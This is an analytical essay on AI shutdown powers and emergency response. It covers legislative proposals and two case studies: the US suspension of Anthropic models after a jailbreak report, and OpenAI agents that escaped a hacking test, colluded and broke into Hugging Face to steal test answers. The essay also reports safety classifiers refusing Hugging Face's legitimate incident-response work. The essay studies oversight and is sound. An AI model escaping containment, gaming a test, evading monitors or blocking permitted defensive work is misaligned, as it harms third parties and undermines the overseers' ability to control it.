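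The UK government rejected the "kill switch" idea in September 2026. A spokesperson told the BBC that people in other countries could still develop or misuse a model that Britain had blocked (BBC report in Slashdot, *UK Government Rejects 'Kill Switch' Idea For Dangerous AI*, 2026). The BBC added that the proposal could still go through Parliament but was unlikely to become law. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, was also doubtful, warning that people in Britain would still be "steamrolled" by American superintelligences (Hale, *You're still going to be steamrolled by the super intelligences*, 2026).

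This objection is about r, the share of the loss that a shutdown averts. Suppose that blocking a model in Britain would cost $100 million and that an attack would do $10 billion of damage there. If the model is running in a British data centre and blocking it would avert half the damage, the threshold probability is 2%. If it is running abroad and a British order would avert only 0.5% of the damage, or $50 million, the order would not be justified even if the attack were certain. The government is right about the foreign attack, but it doesn't follow that Britain should have no power over a model running in Britain.

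The government's own amendments to the same bill would let it act against a company's products on much weaker evidence. A minister could order hospitals, power companies and other essential services to disable or stop using a supplier's goods or services if a risk to national security "arises or could arise" from them. Almost any probability satisfies "could arise", so the main limit is that the minister must consider the order necessary and proportionate. Such an order could probably stop British hospitals from using an AI model, but the model would keep running. *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026) describes a government still struggling to agree on how far AI rules should go.

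| Power | Status | What officials must show | Main source of delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Kill Switch Act | Bill in Congress | A covered incident "has occurred" | Establishing that it occurred |
| Anthropic's draft bill | Under revision | Imminent catastrophic risk | Going to court |
| US export-control letter | In force | "Unacceptable risk" of a prohibited use | Very little |
| EU AI Act | In force | Restriction is "necessary and appropriate" | Ten working days for a response, except in urgent cases |
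| Sobel's clause | Government opposes a shutdown power | Reasonable grounds to believe a compromise poses a catastrophic risk | Finding signs of a compromise |
| UK orders about suppliers | Government amendment | A national security risk that "could arise" | Consultation, unless national security prevents it |

### Fears of misuse

A government that can switch off AI models can also control a tool that millions of people use to read, write and work. It might use safety as an excuse to silence a chatbot that criticised it, or threaten a shutdown to get a favour from a developer. Governments have misused similar powers before. Egypt cut off nearly all internet access for about five days during the protests of early 2011. A 2010 US proposal for emergency cybersecurity powers became notorious as an "internet kill switch", so its sponsors added an explicit ban on shutting down the internet.

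Klaassen and Frazier (2026), in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, say it is "dangerously unclear" who would use an AI kill switch, what it would shut off and when that would be justified. The House bill is open to this criticism because it counts a model hiding an "intention" from a monitor as a covered incident, and a hostile official could probably find something that looks like a hidden intention in any complex model.

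Other critics fear the switch itself. The Washington Examiner's *An 'AI kill switch' won't stop doomsday. It will cause it* (2026) opposes the House bill, arguing that a mandatory switch would cause the disaster it is meant to prevent. For example, criminals might gain control of the switch and turn off a model that hospitals need. In the Commons debate, an MP recalled that Norway and Denmark had found kill switches in hundreds of buses imported from China.

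Under the House bill, the AI company would disable or throttle the technical processes involved, according to the German broadcaster DW. The government would not have its own switch, so criminals would have to break into the company's controls, which exist anyway because developers need to be able to stop their own models. An opinion piece posted online by Rep. Ted Lieu's office argues that federal action would hold AI companies accountable without stopping innovation. This addresses concerns about economic cost but not about political abuse.

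Requiring a second official to approve every shutdown would help protect against abuse, but it could be very expensive. In the first invented table, officials acted on 80% of real dangers and 5% of harmless cases. If two such officials judged independently and both had to agree, they would act on 64% of real dangers and 0.25% of harmless cases. If each shutdown costs $3 billion and prevents $150 billion of damage when the danger is real, requiring both approvals for 1,000 reports, 20 of them real, would save about $150 billion in shutdown costs but allow $480 billion of extra damage.

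A better arrangement would let one official order a short stop and require an independent person, such as a judge, to approve any extension. An official could still abuse a 48-hour shutdown, but could not keep a critical chatbot offline through an election campaign. Legal immunity for honest mistakes should not cover an order given for political reasons. Prompt publicity would help too. Sobel's clause would require a report to Parliament within seven days, while the House bill requires a report to Congress but sets no deadline.

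### Whether anyone could carry out the order

Colgan and colleagues concluded that neither federal nor state officials in the US could quickly and legally stop an AI system by cutting the electricity to its data centre. Heatmap's *Why Electricity Law Would Make It Very Hard to Unplug a Rogue AI* (2026) explains that the rules for the power grid were not designed for an urgent need to disconnect an industrial site, or for the possibility that software running in one building could endanger people thousands of miles away.

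The main federal emergency powers over electricity are meant to let the Energy Department keep power flowing during a shortage or protect the grid from an attack, not shut down an AI. A 2025 Texas law goes further and lets the state's grid operator cut off large new users, such as data centres, but only when the state is running short of power. Legislators could create a similar authority for AI emergencies. Until they do, a utility that disconnected a paying customer at an official's request would be taking a serious legal risk.

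Colgan and colleagues treat cutting the power as the last of six steps. In the earlier steps, the developer, cloud company or data-centre operator acts, usually voluntarily. If they refuse, the realistic option is a court order, which takes time. In an emergency that threatened civilisation, officials might ignore the legal obstacles. The law therefore matters most for moderately dangerous systems and ambiguous warnings, because few officials would break the law over a 4% chance of an attack.

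Delay reduces r, which raises the threshold. The table shows how much the threshold rises in the earlier example of a $3 billion shutdown. That shutdown would avert $150 billion of damage if it took effect immediately, but none once a copy of the model was running elsewhere.

| Time until the order takes effect | Threshold if the chance is 1% an hour | Threshold if the chance is 10% an hour |
|---|---|---|
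| 1 hour, developer cooperates | 2.0% | 2.2% |
| 12 hours, emergency court order | 2.3% | 7.1% |
| 3 days, contested court order | 4.1% | Never worthwhile |
| 14 days, ten working days to respond | 59% | Never worthwhile |

If the danger spreads slowly, waiting for a court hearing adds little risk, and the protection the hearing offers is probably worthwhile. If it spreads quickly, a contested hearing would delay the shutdown until it was pointless. An official could then have the legal power to order a shutdown and strong evidence of danger, but no good reason to give the order.

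If the law requires more proof, officials will order fewer needless shutdowns, but by the time they have gathered that proof, a shutdown may prevent less harm than it causes. This is a good reason to let them order a short pause on weak evidence and to require stronger evidence for anything longer.

Colgan and colleagues criticise current proposals for concentrating on who should decide to stop a system instead of how to carry out the decision. Sobel's clause does better than most, because it would require data centres to install shutdown equipment, provide ministers with secure communication lines and hold regular exercises. Congress could also require data-centre operators to name someone who can receive an order at any hour, and to reserve the right in customer contracts to obey it. An order to the operator is usually better than one to the utility, because the operator controls all the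 power on the site and can leave unrelated customers running.

Developers can usually act faster than any official. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) points out that powerful AI systems run across many computers, so there is "no single plug to pull". It reports that OpenAI is working towards "fully autonomous shutdown procedures for severe issues". These could work within minutes, faster than any court could act. But the company would choose the threshold for a shutdown, and a developer that counts only its own losses will set it too high. Regulators should therefore check both when an automatic shutdown would begin and whether it works.

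### Officials in simulated crises

A fast legal procedure helps only if officials can agree on what to do. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four runs of a RAND exercise in which participants played the US president's most senior national security advisers. In the scenario, rogue AI agents had launched a global cyberattack, and the participants had to recommend a response.

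They favoured incompatible responses depending on whether they thought the attack came from China, terrorists, a rogue AI agent or someone else, so they wanted a way to identify the attacker quickly. Many thought that current capabilities would not be enough, and that responding effectively to a rogue AI might be nearly impossible once it had spread as widely as in the scenario. Their priorities were faster analysis of AI and cyberattacks, more resilient infrastructure and a detailed plan made before a crisis.

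The scenario began after the attack had spread, so it can't show whether the same people would have acted on an early, ambiguous warning. Four simulated meetings are limited evidence of how real officials would behave, but officials in the European exercises also struggled to agree on what they were facing.

Officials don't need to identify the attacker with the same certainty for every response. Suppose there is a 40% chance that a suspected AI model is behind an ongoing attack, and that suspending it would cost $3 billion but avert $50 billion of further damage if it is responsible. The suspension would avert $20 billion of damage on average, so it would be worth ordering at once. A military strike on a country that was 40% likely to be responsible would be far harder to justify, because nobody could undo it if the country turned out to be innocent. A plan for AI emergencies should list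 the steps that make sense whoever is responsible, such as disconnecting hospital equipment from the internet, so that officials can take them before investigators find the source.

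## Two AI emergencies of 2026 judged by these steps

Two emergencies in the summer of 2026 show how the choice between acting and waiting works in practice. In June, the US government acted against two Anthropic models on a warning that Anthropic considered weak. In July, two OpenAI models broke into another company's computers, and OpenAI did not realise its models were responsible until a week after that company had shut them out.

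### The suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on Tuesday 9 June. Both use the same underlying model, which is unusually good at finding and exploiting flaws in software. Fable 5 was for general use, so it had strong safeguards, including classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that block dangerous requests. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a few trusted partners, who used it to defend software.

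The government's order arrived at 5:21 p.m. that Friday, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). It barred all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own employees, from using either model, wherever they lived. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone but kept its other models running.

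The warning came from Amazon researchers who had found a jailbreak, a prompting technique that gets around a model's safeguards. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the technique led Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one.

The government said little in public about its reasons. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that a US official confirmed the Commerce Department had sent the letter. The letter cited national security but gave no specifics, and Anthropic said it had received only verbal evidence of a jailbreak. Anthropic called the order a misunderstanding and said one narrow jailbreak should not be grounds for recalling a product used by hundreds of millions of people. It accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe models, through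 a transparent legal process based on technical facts.

On 26 June the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a group of US organisations. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote to the company that their talks had made "significant progress". The government lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. Bove (2026) calls the result a "fragile truce" in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*.

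By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's AI testing body, tested the old and new safeguards. According to Anthropic, CAISI's researchers agreed that both were extraordinarily strong.

The new classifier also blocks more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. Anthropic has not said how many, but even a low error rate can affect a lot of people. If one coding request in 100,000 is dangerous and the classifier wrongly blocks 1% of the harmless ones, it would block about 1,000 harmless requests for every dangerous one. Each block does little harm because an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead, but the extra blocks continued after the suspension ended.

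### Whether the warning justified the order

Nobody has published the probability that officials had in mind, but we can roughly infer what they must have believed from the cost of the order. By the earlier estimate, taking all of Anthropic's models offline would cost society about $37 million a day if users could switch to something similar, or about $670 million over 18 days. The actual cost was probably lower, since only two models went offline and both were three days old. If officials expected the order to cost $670 million and put the chance of a serious attack at 1%, they would have needed to believe that the suspension would prevent at least $67 billion of damage from such an attack. At a 10% chance, the figure is $6.7 billion.

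A suspension averts damage only if attackers can't get the same help elsewhere. Anthropic found that several weaker models could identify the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tested, including its small model Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration code. If these findings are right, the suspension averted almost no damage, and no probability of attack would have justified it.

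The report was also a weak signal. Anthropic says every safeguard in the industry is open to narrow jailbreaks, so finding one reveals little about whether a model is dangerous. Suppose, with invented figures, that testers find a narrow jailbreak in every dangerous model and in 90% of acceptably safe ones. A report of one would raise the chance of danger from 5% to only 5.5%. A universal jailbreak, which unlocks a wide range of harmful abilities, would be much stronger evidence. If testers found one in 30% of dangerous models and 1% of safe ones, a report of one would raise the chance from 5% to 61%. Thousands of hours of testing before the release had found no universal jailbreak.

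Officials could have quickly checked the most important fact, which was whether other public models could find the same flaws. Anthropic had already said they could in its statement on the day of the order. If a proper check had taken two days, suspending the models in the meantime would have cost about $74 million. If there was a 5% chance that the jailbreak was serious, the suspension was worth that cost only if a serious jailbreak would have done more than $740 million of damage a day.

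Smaller measures were available too. Anthropic can adjust how cautious its classifiers are, so officials could have asked it to send all doubtful cybersecurity requests to an older model while they investigated. An export-control letter is poorly suited to this because it only restricts who may use a model. The order also covered Mythos 5, although the jailbreak concerned Fable 5's safeguards and Mythos 5 had fewer to get around. People defending important software lost access to Mythos 5 as a result, and none of them regained it for two weeks.

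The government handled the end of the suspension better. It restored access in stages, starting with trusted organisations, and Tom's Hardware reports that CAISI reviewed the safeguards before the controls were lifted. But Anthropic's accounts of the original order mention no conditions for lifting it. If the government had asked for a fix and a CAISI test in its letter, Anthropic could have started on both that evening.

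### False alarm or justified precaution

The case for calling it a false alarm is that nobody has reported any harm from the jailbreak, weaker models could do the same work, and CAISI thought well of even the old safeguards. However, both the comparison with weaker models and CAISI's opinion come from Anthropic, which had a strong interest in getting its product back.

The argument that the precaution was justified starts with the model's abilities. Anthropic says Mythos 5 is better at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities than all but the most skilled human experts, and only safeguards kept the public from using the same abilities in Fable 5. Center for AI Safety's *AISN #75* argues that if those safeguards were easy to get around, Fable could pose risks that would lead governments to intervene over any other technology. An official who had just learned of one jailbreak could reasonably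 have feared that a worse one would follow.

Improvements also followed the suspension. Besides the new classifier, Anthropic set up round-the-clock monitoring of jailbreak reports and a programme for outside researchers to submit them, and it promised the government earlier access to powerful new models. These improvements count in favour of the order only if they would not have happened without it. Anthropic could probably have trained the classifier while the model was running, though it might have taken longer or promised the government less.

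Both readings could be correct. Four kinds of evidence would help to settle whether the order was justified.

| Evidence | Would suggest a needless order | Would suggest a justified precaution |
|---|---|---|
| Officials' records from 12 June | Nobody had compared Fable 5 with weaker models | Officials had evidence of abilities that weaker models lacked |
| Tests of the old safeguards with variations of the technique | Variations unlock only routine work | Some variations unlock Fable 5's most dangerous abilities |
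| Customer records from 9 to 12 June | Nobody else had found the technique | Attackers were already trying it |
| Anthropic's response to other jailbreaks | It fixes them as quickly without an order | It fixes them much more slowly |

Anthropic requires Fable's customer data to be kept for 30 days, so the records could have been deleted by mid-July unless someone preserved them.

The published evidence arguably justified pausing Fable 5 for a day or two if officials feared enormous damage. Keeping it off for 18 days was much harder to justify, unless officials knew something they have not disclosed.

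### The break-in at Hugging Face

The second emergency began during an OpenAI test of how well its models could hack. The test used a set of exercises called ExploitGym, and OpenAI had turned off some safeguards to measure the models' full ability. AI agents running on two models got out of the test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, to look for the answers to the test. One model was GPT-5.6 Sol. The other, which did most of the damage, was an internal research model that OpenAI never meant to release.

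OpenAI's technical report and OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describe a series of missed warnings.

| Date in 2026 | What happened | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team saw agents passing notes to one another and reaching the internet without permission | The leaders who handled the July alert did not know how significant this was |
| 27 June | An alert led staff to agents misusing an internal service during the hacking test | On-call staff advised that the test did not need to stop |
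| 5 July | After an outage, staff found that someone had taken administrator-level control of the service | OpenAI shut the service down, fixed the known flaws and resumed testing on 7 July |
| 8 July | Agents reached the internet again | None |
| 11 July | Agents broke into Hugging Face's live systems | None until Hugging Face noticed |
| 13 July | The break-in continued | Hugging Face cut off access |
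| 19 July | An alert showed unusual activity inside OpenAI | OpenAI began stopping the tests |
| 20 July | OpenAI connected its agents to the break-in | It informed Hugging Face, and told the public the next day |

Hugging Face was the first to notice the intrusion, and its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) credits an AI-assisted system that looks for unusual patterns in security data. Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* puts the agents' time inside Hugging Face's systems at about two and a half days, most of it over a weekend. That time could have been shorter. According to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*, several security tools produced signals during the attack, but the alerts did not get the priority they should have had. Hugging Face has since arranged for serious alerts to reach someone within minutes on any day of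 the week.

OpenAI took much longer. Fifty-five days passed between the first confirmed case in May and the discovery that its agents had attacked Hugging Face. The agents had regained internet access 11 days before the alert of 19 July. On 17 July, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as an ordinary customer to ask whether OpenAI's data was safe. The agents were still active, and by 19 July they had gained administrator access to part of OpenAI's research network.

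Both companies contained the incident without a government order, although Hugging Face reported it to law enforcement. OpenAI stopped all use and training of the research model on 25 July. It was already willing to pause a model, since Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) notes that OpenAI had just disclosed a separate case in which it paused an unreleased model that had left its test environment and posted to GitHub.

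A government official with the power to order a shutdown could have done little during the attack. When Hugging Face went public on 16 July, it did not know which model was behind the agents, so the official would not have known which company to order. Schneier (2026), in *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face*, thinks the same attack by a Chinese company's model would have caused an international crisis. During the few days when Hugging Face did not know which model was responsible, nobody there could have ruled out a Chinese one.

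### What harm followed

The agents took about 17,600 recorded actions, most of which failed. They obtained passwords and other credentials, read an internal database and downloaded four private code repositories. Hugging Face found that the only customer content the agents accessed was five datasets, apparently related to the test, and that they had not altered any public models or software. OpenAI found that the agents had used four accounts on other services. Red Sky Alliance's *Rebuilding Hugging Face* reports that the company rebuilt about a third of its infrastructure because staff could not always tell malicious code from harmless test code.

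AI models' safety measures made it harder to respond to the attack. Hugging Face first tried to analyse it with Anthropic's Opus and Fable models, but they "refused a large part of that work", according to *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026). The company had to submit real attack commands, and the safeguards could not tell a defender from an attacker. It switched to an open model from the Chinese company Z.ai and ran it on its own computers.

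Anthropic's published categories include log analysis and incident response among the benign uses that Fable 5's classifiers are not meant to block, so many of the refusals were probably false alarms. Nobody has shown that the classifier added in June caused them, and Opus refused as well. Even so, a government that asks for stricter safeguards should check whether security teams can still use the model, or make sure they have another one ready.

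### Whether an earlier trigger would have worked

OpenAI had enough evidence to stop the test on 27 June. Staff already knew that agents were using an internal service to communicate and to reach other parts of the network. Suppose a one-day pause would have cost $1 million, and an investigation during the pause would have prevented a break-in that did $50 million of damage. The pause was then worth ordering if the probability of such a break-in was above 2%.

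A simple trigger would have stopped any test in which an agent got past its network limits. It would have applied in late May, more than six weeks before the break-in. The trigger also needed a condition for restarting, such as an explanation of why the agents were trying to leave and evidence that the new barriers would hold. OpenAI stopped testing on 5 July, fixed the flaws it knew about and resumed two days later, but the agents found another way out the next day.

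OpenAI has since adopted a stricter rule. If its monitors raise a severe alert and staff cannot conclusively show within 30 minutes that the alert is false, they should pause the activity. The test on 27 June continued because nobody saw a need to stop it, but under the new rule staff would have to justify continuing. This makes sense for an internal test, which can be interrupted with little disruption, but it would be a poor rule for a model that hospitals use.

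According to OpenAI, its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in, which would leave plenty of time for a 30-minute decision. But OpenAI used what it learned from the incident to improve the monitors it later used to study the agents' behaviour. If the current system benefited from the same lessons, its success on this case is weak evidence that it would catch the next one. OpenAI could test the system on incidents its designers have not seen.

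The outside investigation doesn't settle the question either, because it doesn't cover the warnings in May. For *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) spent six days at OpenAI examining the agents' behaviour from 26 June to 13 July. A single case also can't show how often such a trigger would produce false alarms. Dubach points out that one unusual test, with a very capable model and reduced safeguards, is no basis for a base rate. OpenAI could estimate one by counting how many of its past tests would have met the trigger.

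### Whether the federal bill would cover it

The proposed AI Kill Switch Act excludes incidents that occur during structured testing. ExploitGym was structured testing, but Hugging Face had not agreed to be part of it. On the more natural reading, the exclusion stopped applying at the latest when the agents entered Hugging Face's computers. A developer could still argue that everything the agents did was part of the test, since they were trying to solve it throughout.

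That argument also makes it harder to apply another part of the bill, which covers a model that pursues a goal its developer did not intend. OpenAI intended its agents to solve the test, though not by stealing the answers. The secretary would have a stronger case against the agents that stopped working on their own tasks and sought access for the whole group. Even then, the bill may not cover a research model that only OpenAI's staff used.

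The bill would almost certainly exclude the warnings of 27 June and 5 July, because they occurred inside OpenAI's network during a test. So it might apply to the break-in but not to the warnings that could have prevented it. Even if the 27 June alert had been reportable, the 15-day deadline would not have fallen until 12 July, a day after the agents reached Hugging Face.

Congress could write the testing exclusion so that it stops applying once a model gets past the network limits of its test. The bill would then have covered the July escape by 8 July, three days before the break-in. Congress could require only a prompt report and a pause after an escape that harms nobody, to avoid discouraging difficult tests.

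### A scale for jailbreaks

After the June suspension, Anthropic began working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other companies on a common way to rate jailbreaks. Anthropic's early draft scores each one on four criteria:

- **Capability gain** is how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond the tools already available.
- **Breadth** is how many different kinds of attack it helps with.
- **Ease of weaponisation** is how little effort and skill an attacker needs to turn it into a working attack.
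- **Discoverability** is how easily an attacker could learn the technique.

The total gives a Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) level from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical). Each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. If the capability gain is zero, the jailbreak is CJS-0 whatever its other scores. Reviewers can raise the level if the criteria understate the danger, but cannot lower it.

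These criteria supply much of the information used in the cost-loss rule. Capability gain indicates how much harm a suspension could avert, and breadth indicates how large the harm could be. The other two affect how likely an attack is and how soon it might come. An official who receives a vague report that "someone has bypassed the safeguards" can ask the people who found the jailbreak about each of the four criteria.

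The levels could then correspond to different responses. The figures in the next table are invented, except for the cost of suspension, which is the earlier estimate of $260 million a week. Each level is five times as serious as the one before. Sending cybersecurity requests to an older model costs $20 million a week and prevents 60% of the expected loss, while suspending the model prevents all of it.

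| Level | Expected loss in a week | Net saving from using an older model | Net saving from suspension |
|---|---|---|---|
| CJS-1 | $8 million | −$15 million | −$252 million |
| CJS-2 | $40 million | $4 million | −$220 million |
| CJS-3 | $200 million | $100 million | −$60 million |
| CJS-4 | $1 billion | $580 million | $740 million |

On these figures, a CJS-1 jailbreak needs only an ordinary fix, CJS-2 and CJS-3 justify switching to the older model, and only CJS-4 justifies suspension. If Anthropic is right that weaker models could do everything in Amazon's report, that jailbreak was CJS-0. If the government's letter had included a score, the two sides could have argued about a specific number from the first evening.

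The score depends heavily on who measures the capability gain, and a developer has an incentive to find that other models can do the same. CAISI and the people who reported the jailbreak should therefore score the gain separately before they see the developer's figure. The rule against lowering a level protects against pressure from the developer, but it also prevents anyone from correcting an early overestimate.

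The comparison with existing tools can mislead too. Anthropic gives the example of Log4Shell, a severe flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that helped a model find the flaw then would have been serious, but one that did so today would score zero because every security scanner can detect it. That score makes sense for a flaw that people know how to fix. But if several companies release models with equally weak safeguards, each jailbreak will look harmless compared with the others, even though together they make attacks much easier.

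The scale also covers only misuse of a model by people. The agents that broke into Hugging Face would get no score, because nobody had jailbroken them. OpenAI is developing separate severity levels for agents that try to get around their limits or communicate without permission. An emergency office would need both scales, and would have to decide which levels on the two call for the same response.
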